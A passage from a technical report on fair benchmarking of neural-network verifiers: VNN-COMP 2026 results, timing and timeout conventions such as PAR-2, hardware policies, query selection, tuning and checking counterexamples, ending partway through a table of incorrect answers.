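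Its results vary widely between benchmarks. Each cell in the table shows the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Queries | NeuralSAT | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 + 44 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 12 | 6 + 6 | 6 + 6 | 6 + 6 | 5 + 6 |
| Image generation | 21 | 4 + 12 | 8 + 12 | 8 + 12 | 8 + 11 |
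| Certified training | 60 | 16 + 4 | 27 + 11 | 22 + 11 | 6 + 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 104 + 33 | 127 + 33 | 125 + 33 | 88 + 31 |
| Lifetime of aircraft parts | 62 | 45 + 17 | 45 + 17 | 45 + 17 | 45 + 17 |
| CORA | 180 | 24 + 127 | 25 + 127 | 25 + 127 | 24 + 126 |

NeuralSAT roughly matched the leading verifiers on the small fully connected networks but fell behind on the larger image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, it trailed only in the number of proofs. Across the regular track, it still produced more proofs than PyRAT, 1,639 to 1,586.

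NeuralSAT was weaker at finding counterexamples. It found 998, slightly fewer than the 1,007 found by SuperSimple, which relies on a standard gradient-based attack. A better attack would improve NeuralSAT's result without changing its SAT-style search.

Fourth place therefore doesn't measure the value of clause learning. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN differ in their attacks, bounds and software, and NeuralSAT's developers say they did not tune it for individual benchmarks. Running one verifier with clause learning switched on and off would be more informative. Davis and Wu's method, which adds SAT reasoning to Marabou and α,β-CROWN, is well suited to that kind of test.

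### Benchmarks that suit specialised tools

Two VNN-COMP benchmarks have a structure that a specialised tool could exploit. One of them, SAT ReLU, is built from Boolean formulas. In 2026 it had 100 queries, with about 100 seconds for each, and four tools solved them all. The number of queries solved therefore no longer distinguishes these four tools, though their solving times still could.

An ordinary SAT solver could take the original formulas as input and, because they are small, would probably solve each in a fraction of a second. Including its times in the results would show how much time the general verifiers spend recovering Boolean structure that the translation into ReLUs has hidden.

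James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine proposed the other benchmark specifically to compare specialised algorithms with general ones. It uses two-level lattice networks, which compute

$$f(x) = \max_{j}\ \min_{i \in S_j}\ \ell_i(x),$$

where each $\ell_i$ is a linear function and each $S_j$ is a group of them. The largest networks have 64 functions and 64 groups. To find out whether the output can exceed a threshold $c$, an algorithm can take one group at a time and check whether all its functions exceed $c$ at some permitted input. Each check is a single linear program, so 64 of them settle the question. Checking whether the output can fall below $c$ is harder, because every group must then contain a function below $c$ at the same input. These networks have only two inputs, which keeps that manageable.

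General verifiers receive a fully connected version of each network, which hides its lattice structure. The 2026 competition included 32 of these networks, with one query each and about ten minutes per query. None of the 13 entrants describes its tool as a lattice verifier, so the competition compared general tools only with each other.

### Which pairings are missing

None of these experiments compares a native BNN solver, such as MiniSatCS or CryptoMiniSat-BNN, with α,β-CROWN on the same BNN, which would be the most direct test of the claim that SAT-based verification is faster. The traffic-sign networks would allow this comparison once it was settled which inputs count. The 960 queries used by Yang and colleagues are less convenient because they limit the number of flipped bits, while general verifiers are usually designed for a separate range for each input.

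These tests have not compared Marabou with the SAT-based tools either. A fully binarized network would suit both in a first comparison. Amir and colleagues' MNIST network would be a poor choice because they left the sign function out of its first block to improve accuracy. That block's outputs are therefore not binary, and the next layer is not a simple count of true terms.

Integer programming is also worth testing again. Narodytska and colleagues compared SCIP with SAT on translated clauses, and Jia and Rinard's four solvers did not include a MILP solver. Comparing a current commercial MILP solver with MiniSatCS on the same BNNs would show how much of SAT's lead remains when both approaches use their best solvers.

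The experiments also leave out other classifiers that can be written as Boolean formulas. Truth-table networks replace small groups of neurons with lookup tables, logic-gate networks are made of two-input gates, and Tsetlin machines add up votes from simple if-then rules. The BNN results may not hold for these classifiers. A two-input gate needs at most four clauses, so native cardinality constraints, which gave MiniSatCS most of its advantage, would be of little use inside a logic-gate network.

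## How should time limits, hardware and running times be reported?

A native BNN solver uses one processor core and often answers in milliseconds, while α,β-CROWN uses a graphics processor and takes several seconds to start. The result of the missing comparison between them would therefore depend on what the researchers timed, when they stopped each run and which machines they used, even if both programs were given the same network and queries.

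### Several ways to time the same run

Wall-clock time is the time between the start and end of a run. CPU time is the total time that processor cores spend working, so a program that keeps eight cores busy for ten seconds uses 80 seconds of CPU time. CPU time doesn't include work done on a graphics processor. Either measure can cover the whole run or just one part, such as building the formula or solving it. A run that exceeds its memory limit fails, even if it has time left.

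The published times for the large MNIST networks in the 2020 comparison, tested at ε = 0.1, show how much the choice matters. All the ratios below are calculated from those times.

| What counts as running time | BNN (s per image) | ReLU network (s per image) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve time, wall-clock | 0.0025 | 0.27 | 109 |
| Solve time, CPU, if the MILP solver kept eight cores busy | 0.0025 | 2.16 | 870 |
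| Build and solve time | 0.1115 | 157.01 | 1,410 |
| Build and solve time, with one BNN encoding for 1,000 images | 0.0026 | 157.01 | 60,000 |

The second row is uncertain because Xiao and colleagues say only that they ran the solves in parallel over eight cores. If they solved eight images at once with one core each, the CPU-time ratio is still 109. The last row is an upper limit. Unlike the MILP verifier, Jia and Rinard's system can reuse most of its build work for other images, but each image still needs its own input constraints.

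Total time is the safer main figure, as long as the paper also reports build time and solve time separately, because a tool can move work from one stage to the other. The MILP verifier's slow build stage makes the solver's job easier, so a comparison of solve times alone would count the faster solving but not the extra build time. Solve time is still the natural measure for comparing search methods, and Xiao and colleagues concentrate on it for a similar reason.

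The 120-second limit in the 2020 comparison applied only to solving, but the MILP verifier's mean build times for the four large ReLU networks ranged from 157 to 402 seconds. If the limit had covered the whole run, the verifier would probably have run out of time on most images before it started to search.

### What timeouts do to a mean

For the large MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the MILP verifier had a mean solve time of 37.45 seconds and timed out on 24.1% of the images. Xiao and colleagues count each timeout as 120 seconds, so timeouts account for 0.241 × 120 = 28.9 seconds of the mean. The images the verifier solved took 11.2 seconds on average.

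Most of that mean therefore comes from the time limit. With a one-hour limit, the mean could have been as low as about 37 seconds, if the solver had finished every remaining image just after two minutes, or as high as 876 seconds, if it had finished none of them.

The time limit also affects the roughly 6,000-fold speedup from training ReLU networks to be easy to verify. Only the slowest network had a one-hour limit. It timed out on 77% of its images, and those timeouts account for 2,772 seconds of its 2,970-second mean running time. With the two-minute limit used for the other networks, its mean could not have exceeded 120 seconds, and the speedup would have been at most 245-fold.

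Leaving timeouts out is worse, because a tool can then improve its mean by failing on hard queries. A common compromise is the PAR-2 score (penalised average running time with a factor of two), which charges every unsolved query twice the limit. For $n$ queries with a limit of $L$ seconds, of which $k$ are unsolved,

$$\text{PAR-2} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{\text{solved}} t_i + 2Lk\Big),$$

where $t_i$ is the time for query $i$. Xiao and colleagues report enough detail to compute the score for their networks. The next table does this for four of them, using solve time in seconds.

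| ReLU network | Timeouts | Mean, solved queries only | Mean, timeouts counted as 120 s | PAR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, large | 24.1% | 11.2 | 37.5 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, large | 9.6% | 20.3 | 29.9 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, small | 2.47% | 19.9 | 22.3 | 25.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, large | 5.4% | 14.4 | 20.1 | 26.6 |

The MNIST network looks like the easiest of the four if only solved queries count, but the hardest by either of the other measures. Of the networks in the last two rows, the large one has the lower mean when timeouts count as 120 seconds, but the small one has the lower PAR-2 score.

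The factor of two is a convention, and a factor of ten would give the MNIST network a score of 298 seconds. PAR-2 also depends on the time limit, so scores are comparable only between runs with the same limit. Its main advantage is that it penalizes every kind of failure equally. An incomplete tool that returns "unknown" after one second would look fast in a plain mean of running times, but PAR-2 counts that run as twice the limit.

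The mean also depends on which queries it includes. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran five CPU-based verifiers on 2,500 queries about CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU activations, with a one-hour limit, and counted unsolved queries as 3,600 seconds. The averages cover only the 972 queries that at least one of the five tools solved. On these, Neurify averaged 235 seconds and VeriNet 500, about twice as long. Neurify failed on 57 of the 972 and VeriNet on 131, which accounts for 211 and 485 seconds of their averages, so these averages almost entirely reflect how many queries each tool failed to solve. Averages over all 2,500 queries would be about 2,290 and 2,390 seconds, and the tools would look nearly equal.

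### Start-up time

A verifier has to load its software libraries and read the network before it can start on a query. To measure this overhead, the VNN-COMP organisers ran each tool on trivial networks and took its shortest time. Ladner and colleagues report 0.9 seconds for nnenum, 3.2 for NeuralSAT, 5.6 for α,β-CROWN and 10.9 for ACT, the slowest. The organisers adjusted the time limits to account for this overhead, which did not otherwise affect the scores because speed earns no points in the competition.

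A start-up time of a few seconds hardly matters when the limit is several minutes, but it would far exceed the time needed for easy BNN queries. EEV took 0.0162 seconds per image to build and solve its queries for the small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, and α,β-CROWN's start-up time is about 350 times as long. If researchers timed α,β-CROWN from launch and EEV only from the start of the build stage, they would report EEV as hundreds of times faster even if α,β-CROWN verified the network instantly.

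One remedy is to subtract the overhead, which works with any existing tool and keeps each query separate but isn't precise enough for very short runs. The published overheads are rounded to a tenth of a second, so each could be off by 0.05 seconds, three times EEV's running time. Start-up time can also vary between runs, and a large network may take longer to load than a trivial one, so subtracting the shortest measured time tends to leave some of the overhead in the result.

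The alternative is to start each tool once and give it many queries. Over a batch of 1,000, α,β-CROWN's start-up would add less than 0.006 seconds per query. People measuring a network's certified accuracy would normally do this too. Starting α,β-CROWN afresh for each of the 10,000 MNIST test images would take more than 15 hours in start-up alone, whereas EEV needs less than three minutes to verify the small network on all of them.

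Batches, however, measure how many queries a tool finishes per hour, which can be a poor guide to how long a single query takes. In a batch, a SAT-based tool can reuse its encoding, and a tool on a graphics processor may be able to work on several queries at once. Time limits also become harder to enforce, because one difficult query could delay the rest of the batch unless the tool itself stops work on it. Ladner and colleagues list a batch mode among their ideas for future competitions. Until one exists, subtracting start-up time seems adequate for queries that take much longer than start-up, while queries that take a fraction of a second need batches.

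### Which machine each tool should get

The simplest hardware policy is to run every tool on the same machine. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, tested three verifiers, giving each run 28 processor cores, 448 GB of memory and one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. With identical hardware, differences in running time come from the software, and other researchers know what they need to repeat the test. But a SAT solver that uses one core would leave the other 27 cores and the graphics processor idle, so its running time would be accurate but measured on a machine that nobody would buy to run it.

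VNN-COMP instead lets each team choose between cloud machines that cost the same to rent. In 2026, one option had 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and no graphics processor. Another had 32 virtual processors and an Nvidia A10G graphics processor, and the third had 8 virtual processors and a V100. Ten of the 13 tools ran on the A10G machine, three on the one without a graphics processor, and none on the V100. The argument for this policy is that users pay for computing, so each tool should run on the hardware that suits it best at a given price.

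Even on machines of equal cost, a comparison is unfair to a single-core solver if each machine handles one query at a time. König points out that CPU-based tools can run a separate query on every core, while a GPU-based tool uses the whole graphics processor for one query. Suppose a query takes 60 seconds on one core and 10 seconds on the graphics processor. The GPU-based tool is six times faster on a single query, but in a minute it would finish six queries, while 64 copies of the single-core solver could finish 64 on the CPU machine. Each copy would have 4 GB of memory, which was enough for MiniSatCS on all 960 BNN queries in the test by Yang and colleagues. Copies that run side by side slow each other down, so the real advantage would be smaller, but it could easily reverse the ranking.

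The third policy fixes the resources for each run. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes how the main competition for software verifiers does this. Every run gets four processing units, 15 GB of memory and 15 minutes of CPU time on one of a set of identical machines. The program BenchExec measures CPU time and memory and enforces the limits. CPU time is added up over all the units, so a tool that keeps all four busy reaches the limit in less than four minutes of elapsed time. This prevents parallel tools from gaining an advantage simply by using more hardware. CPU time also breaks ties in the ranking.

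Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroCodeBench*, used BenchExec to run six software verifiers on neural-network code written in C, with two cores, 6 GB of memory and 900 seconds of CPU time per task. All six tools run on ordinary processors. A limit on CPU time doesn't capture the work that α,β-CROWN does on a graphics processor, so these limits aren't enough for a fair comparison between α,β-CROWN and MiniSatCS.

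König gave every tool an hour per query. CPU-based tools ran on one core with 3 GB of memory, while GPU-based tools had a whole graphics processor and no memory limit. The thesis compares the two groups directly but also analyses them separately, because an hour on one core and an hour on a graphics processor are very different amounts of computing.

For SAT-based tools, two experiments would probably be more informative than any single policy. The first would give all the CPU-based tools, including MILP solvers, one core and the same memory, with BenchExec enforcing the limits. This would show which search method is most efficient. The second would include the GPU-based tools and give every team a machine of the same price and the entire set of queries, which it could run in parallel or in batches. This would measure the cost of verifying a whole test set, which is closer to what a user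 wants to know.

### How long to let a query run

Benchmark authors often have to set time limits to fit the total time allowed. In VNN-COMP, whoever proposes a benchmark sets the limit for each query, but the limits across the benchmark may total at most six hours. The 480-second limit for the traffic-sign BNNs is exactly six hours divided by 45 queries, so it probably has little to do with how long those networks take to verify.

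Raising the time limit sometimes adds few solved queries. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with a 600-second limit on 500 queries about a CIFAR-10 network from the "Marabou" benchmark of an earlier VNN-COMP. It solved 193 queries and used 51.7 computing hours, 51.2 of them on the 307 queries that timed out. None of the three verifiers they tested solved more than 15 of these queries after the first ten seconds. A ten-second limit would therefore have cut α,β-CROWN's computing time by a factor of more than 50 and lost at most 15 of its 193 answers.

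The same verifier needs a longer limit on other networks. For a small fully connected MNIST network, α,β-CROWN solved 868 of 960 queries and took more than a minute on average for each one it solved. A pilot run on a few dozen queries would show which case applies. If almost all the answers arrive early, researchers can shorten the limit and use the saved time to run more queries.

Results for a short time limit can be read off a longer run only if the tool behaves the same way whatever the limit. On that MNIST network, α,β-CROWN spent up to 240 seconds, or 40% of its time limit, tightening its bounds with a MILP solver. With a limit of 100 seconds, it would presumably have moved on to the next stage after 40 seconds, so its results could differ from those in the first 100 seconds of a longer run. VNN-COMP passes the limit to each tool, so its entrants can also adjust their behaviour to it.

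Another way to save time is to stop runs that are unlikely to finish. Kaulen and colleagues trained a classifier that predicts every ten seconds whether a run will reach the time limit. It uses measurements such as the number of branches in the search, the current bounds and the number of unstable neurons. If the classifier is at least 99% confident that the run will reach the limit, their method ends the run and records the query as unsolved. They tested the method by replaying recorded runs of α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval on up to 11 benchmarks. On average it saved 64% of the running time and lost very few answers.

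The confidence threshold controls the trade-off. The table shows results for VeriNet on 500 queries about a CIFAR-100 network.

| Confidence needed to stop a run | Queries solved | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 233 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 268 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 279 | 19.5 |
| No early stopping | 279 | 40.3 |

The 64% saving leaves out the computation needed for training. Kaulen and colleagues trained separate classifiers for each verifier and benchmark, using four fifths of the queries, each of which had to run until it finished or reached the time limit. The method also works less well with few training examples. On the Marabou benchmark, it stopped about half of the VeriNet runs that would have succeeded after more than ten seconds, and VeriNet's total fell from 176 to 168. On a small convolutional MNIST network, α,β-CROWN lost 10 of its 979 answers.

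Early stopping still gives a valid lower bound on certified accuracy, because an abandoned query never counts as proved. In a comparison of verifiers, however, it could favour the tool whose timeouts are easiest to predict, so it is better suited to preliminary work such as tuning, with full-length runs for the final results. A clause-learning SAT solver would also need its own measurements, because many of the measurements used here describe a branch-and-bound search.

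### What every paper should report

A reader should be able to recompute the headline speedup under a different convention. That requires the following information.

- Wall-clock time and CPU time for every query, in a public file, with build time and solve time listed separately. The paper should also say which parts of the build a tool can reuse for other queries.
- The time limit, the stages it covers and whether the tool received it as an input.
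- The number of proofs, counterexamples, timeouts, memory failures, crashes and "unknown" answers for each tool.
- The queries included in each average and the time charged for an unsolved one. A median and a PAR-2 score should accompany any mean.
- Start-up time on a trivial network, and whether the reported times include it.
- The processor model, the cores and memory available to each query, any graphics processor, and the rental price of a comparable machine.
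- How many queries ran on the machine at the same time.
- The versions and settings of the verifier and of any solver it calls, with the number of repeated runs if the tool makes random choices.
- Any rule for stopping runs early, including the computing time spent on training it.
- The origin of any times copied from another paper, with the hardware and limit used there.

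## Who should choose the networks, the queries and the tool settings?

A paper can report every running time and still mislead readers if its authors picked queries that suit one tool. König notes that researchers often test a verifier on a few benchmarks created only to evaluate it, and compare it with rivals chosen for unclear reasons. For example, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) extended NeuralSAT in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* and reported that it could then solve 12 times as many problems, based partly on a benchmark they introduced in the same paper.

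VNN-COMP covers a wider range of benchmarks, but tool developers supply many of those too. At least 13 of the 24 regular-track benchmarks in 2026 came from people who had also entered a tool, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team. Developers know which queries are hard, so it makes sense to ask them for benchmarks, but the rules they use to select queries can change the ranking.

### Removing the queries that basic bounds can prove

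The α,β-CROWN team built its CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks from random test images, then removed every query it could prove with basic CROWN, the simplest form of the tool's bound propagation. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the verifier starts splitting the input box only if its first bounds are inconclusive. The filter therefore removes queries that need no search. The team said it did this to make the benchmark more challenging, since the networks had already been trained with CROWN.

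The effect of the filter depends on the rival. Suppose there are 100 queries, of which CROWN can prove 60, and three imaginary tools.

| Tool | Solved of the 60 | Solved of the other 40 | Total without filter | Total with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: CROWN bounds, strong search | 60 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| B: CROWN bounds, weaker search | 60 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| C: unrelated method | 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

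The filter increases A's small lead over B to a twofold lead and eliminates A's lead over C. A SAT-based tool would be in C's position, so this filter would probably help it against α,β-CROWN. Removing the queries that MiniSatCS solves in a few milliseconds would help α,β-CROWN in the same way. Either filter is reasonable for measuring progress on hard queries, but the results no longer show how much of the full test set each tool can verify.

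### Sorting queries by one tool's running time

For the certified-training benchmark, Kaulen instead took the 60,000 queries from the α,β-CROWN runs described earlier, grouped them by running time, and drew a fixed number per network from each group.

| α,β-CROWN's running time | Queries drawn per network | Queries in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 s | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 s | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |
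| Timeout at 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |

Timeouts were 5% of the original queries but are 30% of the benchmark, or 18 queries. This works against α,β-CROWN, which had already failed on those queries with a time limit longer than the competition's average of 360 seconds. The two middle groups may favour it, because they contain 30 queries that only α,β-CROWN was known to be able to solve. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 38 queries to Vibecheck's 33, but it is hard to say whether a random sample would have given it a bigger lead.

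Readers can partly undo the sorting by weighting each group by its original size. If group $h$ had $N_h$ of the $N$ original queries, and a tool solved $s_h$ of the $n_h$ drawn from it, the estimated share that the tool would solve is

$$\sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\cdot\frac{s_h}{n_h}.$$

At ε = 2/255, each sampled timeout represents about 219 original queries for one CIFAR-10 network and about 478 for the other. With only three sampled timeouts per network, one lucky proof would change the estimate considerably.

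It would be fairer to sort the queries by difficulty using several tools of different kinds. For a BNN benchmark, these could be MiniSatCS, a MILP solver and α,β-CROWN, and the fastest of the three would set each query's difficulty. A query would then count as hard only if all three were slow or failed to solve it. The benchmark would need to include many queries from the easy group, because that group would contain queries that one tool solves at once and the others can't solve at all.

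### Random sampling and the mix of answers

The simplest safeguard is to draw the images at random and publish the list before anyone runs a verifier. König sampled 100 images for each of 79 networks and focused on a single radius, ε = 0.012. Random sampling kept the tools' results from influencing the choice of images, but the answers were still unevenly split. Each row below covers 2,500 queries on ReLU networks and counts those that at least one tool settled.

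| Dataset | Tools | Settled | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | five CPU-based | 1,913 | 169 | 1,744 |
| CIFAR-10 | five CPU-based | 972 | 946 | 26 |
| MNIST | three GPU-based | 2,308 | 128 | 2,180 |
| CIFAR-10 | three GPU-based | 2,364 | 2,262 | 102 |

The MNIST queries mainly test whether a tool can prove robustness, while the CIFAR-10 queries mainly test whether it can find counterexamples. On four benchmarks of large image classifiers, Davis and Wu found that α,β-CROWN's opening attack settled every violated query that the tool solved, before branch and bound began. Those queries therefore couldn't show whether the SAT reasoning Davis and Wu added improved the search.

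Benchmark authors can improve the mix of queries with and without counterexamples by using a few pilot images to choose the radius for each network, for instance so that a standard attack fails on about half of them. Some of the images on which the attack fails will still have counterexamples, so the final balance is uncertain.

Even a random property generator can produce one answer more often than the other. In Ferlez's lattice benchmark, a random threshold is about equally likely to fall inside or outside the network's output range, and each query is equally likely to test whether the output can be above the threshold or below it. A counterexample always exists when the threshold is inside the range and exists half the time when it is outside, so about three quarters of the queries should have one. The benchmark's description mentions a bias in this direction.

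Queries that repeat an image at several radii give partly redundant information. The 45 traffic-sign queries use nine images, three for each network. A counterexample at radius 3 is also a counterexample at radii 5, 10 and 15, so one successful attack can settle four queries. Using more images at one or two radii would probably be more informative for the same computing time.

Sampling images at random also doesn't correct for how the networks were chosen. König took the networks from published work so that they would be typical of the field. At least 24 of the 41 MNIST networks came from the repository of ERAN, an earlier verification toolkit, and one of the eight tools in the study, MN-BaB, builds on ERAN.

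### Generating networks by design

GDVB, a benchmark generator that Dong Xu and colleagues introduced in *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (2020), makes the choice of networks more systematic. It starts from one network and property and varies features that affect difficulty, such as the number of neurons, the number of layers and the input size. Covering every combination of five features with three levels each would require 243 networks. GDVB instead uses a covering array, a set of combinations in which every pair of levels from different features appears at least once. This requires only about a dozen networks.

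This shows roughly where each tool starts to fail as networks grow. For BNNs, Jia and Rinard's results suggest adding the sparsity of each layer and the size of the cardinality bounds to the list of features, since both changed solving times by orders of magnitude. Each combination of features would still need several random seeds, as with the CORA networks.

ReluSplitter, the generator behind one of the VNN-COMP benchmarks, changes difficulty without changing the function that the network computes. It rewrites stable neurons, whose inputs never cross zero, so that they become unstable. The following identity shows how this can work. For any $z$ and any constant $\tau$,

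$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \text{ReLU}\big(\tau + \text{ReLU}(z-\tau) - \text{ReLU}(\tau - z)\big).$$

If $z$ lies between 1 and 3, the original ReLU is always active and a verifier can treat it as linear. With $\tau = 2$, the inputs of both inner ReLUs range from −1 to 1, so the verifier has to approximate these ReLUs or split on them. At $z = 2.5$, the right-hand side is 2 + 0.5 − 0 = 2.5, the same as the original ReLU's output.

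Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen proposed ReluSplitter because many older queries had become too easy, or were too hard, to distinguish between modern verifiers. The 2026 benchmark contains original queries from four earlier benchmarks, along with harder versions that get three times the time limit. An original query and its harder version have the same correct answer, so a tool that solves only the original is sensitive to how the network is written.

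Versions made harder in this particular way might also suit a tool that learns clauses, such as NeuralSAT, which Nguyen helps develop. In the identity above, the two inner ReLUs are never active together, which is easy to express as a clause. The method doesn't carry over directly to BNNs, where a stable neuron is a constant rather than a linear function.

### Voting on which benchmarks count

Tool participants in VNN-COMP vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of them vote for it, and any other benchmark with at least one vote goes into an extended track with its own ranking. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks and the extended track had six.

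The vote prevents one team from filling the main ranking with queries that only its own tool can read. It could also keep out useful benchmarks that most tools don't support. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track were available only in VNN-LIB 2.0, which may have lost them votes. A benchmark of BNNs in Boolean form would face the same problem, since no dedicated BNN solver took part. But entrants don't seem to vote purely out of self-interest, since the traffic-sign BNNs are in the regular track even though only three tools settled any of those queries.

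### Default settings or tuned settings

VNN-COMP runs each tool with parameters supplied by its developers, who see the benchmarks in advance. According to Ladner and colleagues, the developers of the NNV verifier tailor their approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers do not. A competition result therefore reflects the developers' tuning effort as well as the tool itself.

König instead ran all eight verifiers with their default settings, as someone who had just downloaded them probably would. Most verifiers have dozens of parameters, and tuning them takes expertise and computing time. Ideally, a paper would report results with both default settings, to show what a typical user gets, and tuned settings, to show what the method can do. It shouldn't compare a tuned tool with an untuned rival and credit the whole difference to the method.

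Tuning can make a verifier much faster. König, van Rijn and Hoos automatically tuned the solver settings of two verifiers based on integer programming and combined several configurations into a portfolio. This reduced CPU time by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify, the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, and 10.3 for Venus. A 4.7-fold gain is larger than many of the differences that papers report between similar tools, though it would not have closed the gap in the 2020 comparison, where the smallest total speedup would have fallen from 338 to about 72.

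Automated configuration treats a verifier as a program with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and searches for the values with the lowest average cost over a set $T$ of training queries:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{q \in T} c(\theta, q).$$

Automated configuration could search for the settings with the lowest PAR-2 score. *Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN* (Kaulen and Hoos, 2026) applies this kind of search to the strongest of the general verifiers. It makes it easier to tune tools fairly, because a researcher can give each tool the same computing time for tuning without being an expert in any of them.

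As with the tuning of network training, the final test should use data that was not used for tuning. A related problem in machine learning is overtuning, where a model keeps improving on the tuning data but gets worse on new data. In an abstract for the COSEAL (2026) workshop, Schröder and colleagues report overtuning in a wide range of tuning studies and list small datasets among the settings where it is most pronounced. Many verification benchmarks are small. One in VNN-COMP has only 12 queries, too few to split into training and test sets.

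The tuning budget also has to be realistic. The time limits in the regular track add up to 132 hours, so trying 100 settings on the whole track could take up to 13,200 hours, or about a year and a half on one machine. MiniSatCS could try 100 settings on a set of easy BNN queries in minutes. As with training, giving each tool equal computing time lets the faster one benefit from its speed. Settings chosen by hand, such as MiniSatCS's random guessing, should also count towards the budget, and a fair test would have given unmodified MiniSat the same option.

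### Running rivals under restrictions

Some studies limit the resources tools can use. Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *PEREGRINN*, ran their new verifier and four rivals in virtual machines with one processor core and 30 GB of memory each. PEREGRiNN's average speedup ranged from 1.25 times over nnenum to 1.85 times over Marabou.

The limit on cores was the same for every tool, including the study's own, so it was a reasonable way to compare how efficiently the tools search. Like any such limit, it could still affect the ranking if one tool normally spreads a query over many cores and another can't. PEREGRiNN also came out 1.35 times ahead of Venus in the study, a much smaller factor than Venus later gained from automated configuration. The configuration experiments used different queries, but tuning might still eliminate a lead of this size.

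Switching off part of a rival tool is harder to justify. A study of proof search could reasonably disable attacks, since they settle many violated queries without any search, but it would have to disable them in the new tool as well. PEREGRiNN, for example, starts by testing random inputs for a counterexample, so a comparison without attacks would need to turn off this step too. If researchers disable a feature only in the rival, they should also report results for the rival's normal version, because that is the version people can use.

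### An untuned baseline

Kaulen entered SuperSimple in VNN-COMP 2026 partly to show how far a non-expert could get with simple methods and modest hardware. SuperSimple also helps identify benchmarks that have become too easy to show differences between modern tools. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the regular track, or 46%, on a machine without a graphics processor. The next table compares its results on four benchmarks with those of α,β-CROWN.

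| Benchmark | SuperSimple: proofs | α,β-CROWN: proofs | SuperSimple: counterexamples | α,β-CROWN: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| Certified training | 0 | 27 | 11 | 11 |

CORA is too easy to distinguish between good tools. On CIFAR-100, the filter worked as intended and SuperSimple proved nothing, although running large networks without a graphics processor may also have prevented some proofs. SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN on the last two benchmarks, so the two tools differ there only in their proofs.

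A BNN benchmark could use a similar baseline, such as a standard attack followed by an off-the-shelf SAT solver on translated clauses, both with default settings. If the baseline solved almost every query, the benchmark would need harder ones. Readers could also use the baseline to interpret a reported speedup, by checking how much faster the new tool is than simple methods that anyone could run.

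## How can a benchmark detect a verifier that gives wrong answers?

A bug that makes a verifier skip part of its search also makes it faster, so a comparison of running times must also check the answers. Sat answers are easy to check by running the network on the input the verifier returns. An unsat answer is a claim about every permitted input, so running the network on a million of them might expose a mistake but can't confirm the answer. Most verifiers produce no other evidence for their unsat answers.

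### Checking a counterexample

Even a sat answer can be hard to judge when it depends on rounding. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the query's constraints, as long as the error was within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem being solved. Suppose a network returns $2x$, the input $x$ may be at most 0.5, and a violation needs an output of at least 1.00005. The largest possible output is 1, so the property holds. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, $x = 0.5001$ would be accepted as an input, and its output is 1.0002. One tool could prove the property, another could return $x = 0.5001$ as a counterexample, and both answers would count as correct.

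The 2026 edition used a stricter procedure.

1. The organisers take only the input from the tool's counterexample file and ignore any outputs listed there.
2. They check the input against the original constraints, with no tolerance.
3. They run the network on it in a fixed environment, using version 1.26.0 of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor.
4. If the outputs meet the query's conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any tool that answered unsat.
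5. If the outputs miss by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample goes into a separate class. The tool gets full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that answered unsat.

In the example, $x = 0.5001$ now fails at step 2. However, $x = 0.5$ gives an output only 0.00005 too low, so it falls into the separate class. Both tools would still earn full points, but the wrong answer could no longer lower the other tool's score. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also rounds, so very close to a boundary it could still contradict a proof that is correct for real numbers.

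The output tolerance is less helpful for BNNs. If a sum inside the network is almost zero, a rounding error can flip a neuron's output and change the sums in the next layer by a whole unit or more. A tool could then lose points for a counterexample that is valid in exact arithmetic. Storing integer bounds, as described earlier, would avoid this.

### What the error counts include

In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect.

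| Tool | Incorrect answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on aircraft collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

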